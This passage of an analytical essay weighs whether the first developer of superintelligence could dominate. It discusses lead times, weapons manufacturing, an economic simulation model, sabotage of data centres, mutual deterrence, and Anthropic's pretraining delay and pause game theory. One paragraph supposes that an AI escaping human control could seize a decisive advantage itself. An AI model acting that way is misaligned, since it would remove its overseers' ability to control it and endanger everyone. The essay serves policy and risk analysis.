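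Christiano took one other route to dominance more seriously. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find that it had 90%. He thought this unlikely, and even less likely if people could see the change coming. By late 2026 many investors and governments did see it coming, so a complete surprise has become harder to imagine.

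### Whether faster progress shortens the lead a winner needs

Kokotajlo conjectured in 2019 that the lead a project needs for a decisive advantage shrinks as technological progress speeds up. He later retracted a claim about how leads change during automated research, but that retraction doesn't settle whether the 2019 conjecture is true.

The 1991 Gulf War shows how the conjecture would work. A US-led coalition defeated Iraq's large army in about 100 hours of ground fighting and lost fewer than 300 people. Suppose the coalition's technology was 25 years ahead and domination always takes a gap of that size. Then

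lead needed = 25 years / (pace of progress compared with normal)

If military technology advances ten times as fast as usual, the leader must be two and a half years ahead. At 100 times the usual pace, it must be three months ahead, which is about the typical gap between the top AI companies since 2024.

Under the conjecture, a three-month lead could be decisive, but only if weapons development sped up enormously along with AI software. The coalition that fought Iraq already had large numbers of modern tanks and aircraft when the war began, whereas a leader three months ahead would have to design, test and build its new weapons within those three months. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

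### The case for dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument that the first developer of superintelligence will dominate. On this account, AI takes over AI research, and progress becomes so fast that a small lead grows into one that nobody can close. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Finally, it uses those weapons, or the threat of them, to shut down every other AI project, which makes its position permanent.

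Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, believes a lead of only months could be decisive if AI research speeds up enough. In that time, he argues, the leading developer could go from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level. He expects superhuman hacking to matter early, because it might disable existing armed forces before anyone had built new weapons in large numbers.

Anthropic made a commercial version of this argument in a 2023 pitch to investors. It expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." So far this looks wrong, at least for large companies, since Google ranked low in September 2026 but had recovered by November. But people still do much of the research at the leading companies, and the argument is mainly about what happens once AI does most of it.

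### Building weapons takes time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage is less likely than supporters of an AI race suppose. They argue from research on earlier general-purpose technologies that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so better AI may not speed up manufacturing much for some time.

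A short lead may give little advantage in manufacturing. Suppose a leader needs a million new drones, starts by making 10,000 a month, and doubles its output every six months. It would reach a million in about 22 months. By then, a rival that did the same thing three months later would have about 680,000, so the leader would be stronger but far from able to dominate.

In the long run, the leader's stock in this example is larger than its rival's by a factor of

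2^(lead / time for output to double)

If both sides' output doubled every six months, a developer with a three-month lead would produce about 1.4 times as much as its rival. If robots could build more robot factories fast enough to double output every month, it would produce 8 times as much. A short lead in weapons production therefore becomes dangerous only if manufacturing starts to grow extremely fast.

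Cyberweapons are an exception because copying software takes almost no time. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving countries with strong hacking abilities. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for that reason, and its lead in hacking disappeared within months. A much larger jump in hacking ability might work against unprepared armed forces, but the attacker would still have to disable nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once.

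Rivals could also steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of security, level 5 means a developer can withstand top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and that reaching level 4 or 5 would very likely take more than a few months. A leader that wants to keep a lead of many capability levels may therefore have to start improving its security long before it has that lead.

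Very rapid AI research could create a large enough lead for lasting dominance, but it would leave less time to make sure the AI stays under human control. If the AI escaped that control, it might gain a decisive advantage instead of the country that built it.

### RAND's economic version

A country might also come to dominate others by getting much richer. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage, in which the leader's advantages reinforce one another until the follower can't realistically restore the balance.

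This could happen even if AI research never accelerates by itself. AI earns the leader money, the leader buys more chips and data centres, and the extra hardware lets it use more AI and learn from that use. When hardware is scarce and investors react quickly, the gaps grow if

β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ)

Here μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and λ₃ plays the same role for the hardware gap as λ₁ does for the technology gap. As in Sytsma's other equations, β is the strength of learning from use, and a negative λ means that a gap shrinks by itself.

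Reinvestment would have to be very large for this to work. If λ₁ is −0.14 and λ₃ is −0.2, then even with the strongest learning that Sytsma considers (β = 1), μ has to be above roughly 0.025. Sytsma converts this to investing about an extra 2.5% of GDP in AI infrastructure every year. A large country might manage this, but a single company hardly could.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with many different parameter values. According to Sytsma's summary of the research, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, with the gap still growing, in 40% to 60% of them, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. Self-reinforcing AI progress played a part in 96% of these cases. Economic accumulation alone produced this outcome in only 82 simulations, nearly always through hardware.

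These percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend heavily on the values Sytsma chose to try, especially for λ₁, which ranges from −0.30 to 0.50. If the simulations drew evenly from that range, more than 60% of them had a technology gap that grew on its own. Someone who thinks such gaps usually fade would choose a different range and get far fewer cases of dominance. The model also leaves out alliances and measures income instead of military power.

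Even when a small lead becomes economic dominance, rivals usually have years to respond. Among the simulations that reached the 100-fold gap, the median time was about 10 years when AI progress reinforced itself and 14.5 years when it didn't, though a few took only three years.

Acting early helps the follower a lot, because the gap is still small. Sytsma tested a policy of slowing the leader's AI progress and restricting its access to what it needs to expand. When the policy began with the leader already five times as rich as the follower, it prevented dominance in over 90% of the cases that depended on accumulation, but only 12% of those that depended on self-reinforcing AI progress.

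### Sabotage and attack

A country that expected a rival to gain permanent control over it might go beyond restricting trade and sabotage, hack or bomb the rival's data centres. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make weapons. A strike on American or Chinese data centres would be riskier because, unlike Iraq, both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

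Katzke and Futerman argue that belief in a decisive advantage makes such attacks more likely. If a government is convinced that its rival's AI project will end its independence, it may prefer a limited war now to certain defeat later, and it would have to attack before the project succeeded. The leader could avoid this danger if rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or still thought they could win. But a project that needs enormous data centres would be very difficult to hide, and rivals who are far behind won't believe they can win.

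The leader can't dominate anyone with a small lead, but a large and visible lead gives other countries a reason to strike. The leader would be safest from a strike if its lead went from small to decisive too quickly for anyone to react, but its own staff would then have the least time to check what their AI was doing.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which no country would try to build superintelligence alone because each would expect the others to sabotage its project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow AI progress for a while, but not permanently. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers do the same work without huge data centres, leaving attackers with no obvious target.

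The threat could also lead to war by accident. If developers became good at stopping hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only credible threat left. A government might then fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden training run was under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't know whether this arrangement or an open race would be more likely to lead to nuclear war.

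### Spending the lead on safety

A leader can also use its lead to slow down. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). No safety incident prompted the delay.

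Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a typical 90-day lead. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so by January its staff will have better methods for the training run.

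Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how much these waits would postpone superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stricter limit on the share of computing power that companies can spend on making AI more capable.

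| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months to fully automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
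| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Capping research on capabilities at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year, to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

A 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies to each new model. Each wait adds less than 14 days, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates broadly agree, but they aren't independent, because they all came from the AI Futures Project's staff or its model.

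The mathematician Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day promise is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he should stop.

If the estimates are right, Anthropic has given up very little of its lead in capability, because a delay that postpones dangerous AI by only two or three days sets back Anthropic's own progress towards it by about as much. The company could still lose customers if its next model comes out six weeks late. The extra work on security and alignment may be worth doing even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

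It is also unclear how much of the delay is a real sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

### Does pausing give the lead away?

Critics of a longer pause say it would hand the lead to China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, making this objection to a proposed ban on superintelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

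Whether to stop also depends on who would take over. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post imagined a company that thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company develops it quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. By those estimates, the company would make things worse by stopping alone. The argument depends on the company judging itself accurately, and every competitor might rate itself just as highly.

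Roussel and colleagues used game theory to study when a country would pause out of self-interest. They treat racing as carrying a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone. In a simplified version of their calculation, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe costs C. If a leader has a 90% chance of winning when it races and 60% when it pauses, then

value of racing = 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C

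value of pausing = 0.6

The leader should pause if a catastrophe would be more than 1.1 times as bad for it as winning would be good. If its lead were large enough that it would still have an 80% chance of winning after a pause, it should pause even if a catastrophe were no worse for it than losing.

In the full model, too, countries that are nearly level are the most tempted to race. A leader that is far ahead may pause while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. If both countries fear a catastrophe enough, each prefers a joint pause to a joint race, but only if it trusts the other to stop as well. Real governments would also disagree about the size of C, and they would act on their beliefs about the risk, whether or not those beliefs are right.

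Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, he would want American developers to resume, but to go as slowly as they could without losing.

American companies could slow down for much longer together than any of them could alone. A company with a 90-day lead over its nearest rival would lose first place if it stopped for more than 90 days. If all the leading American companies stopped at once, their lead over China would be what mattered, and Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. He thought developers could do this by coordinating, without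 giving up the American lead. By his own figures, a complete stop of that length would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too.
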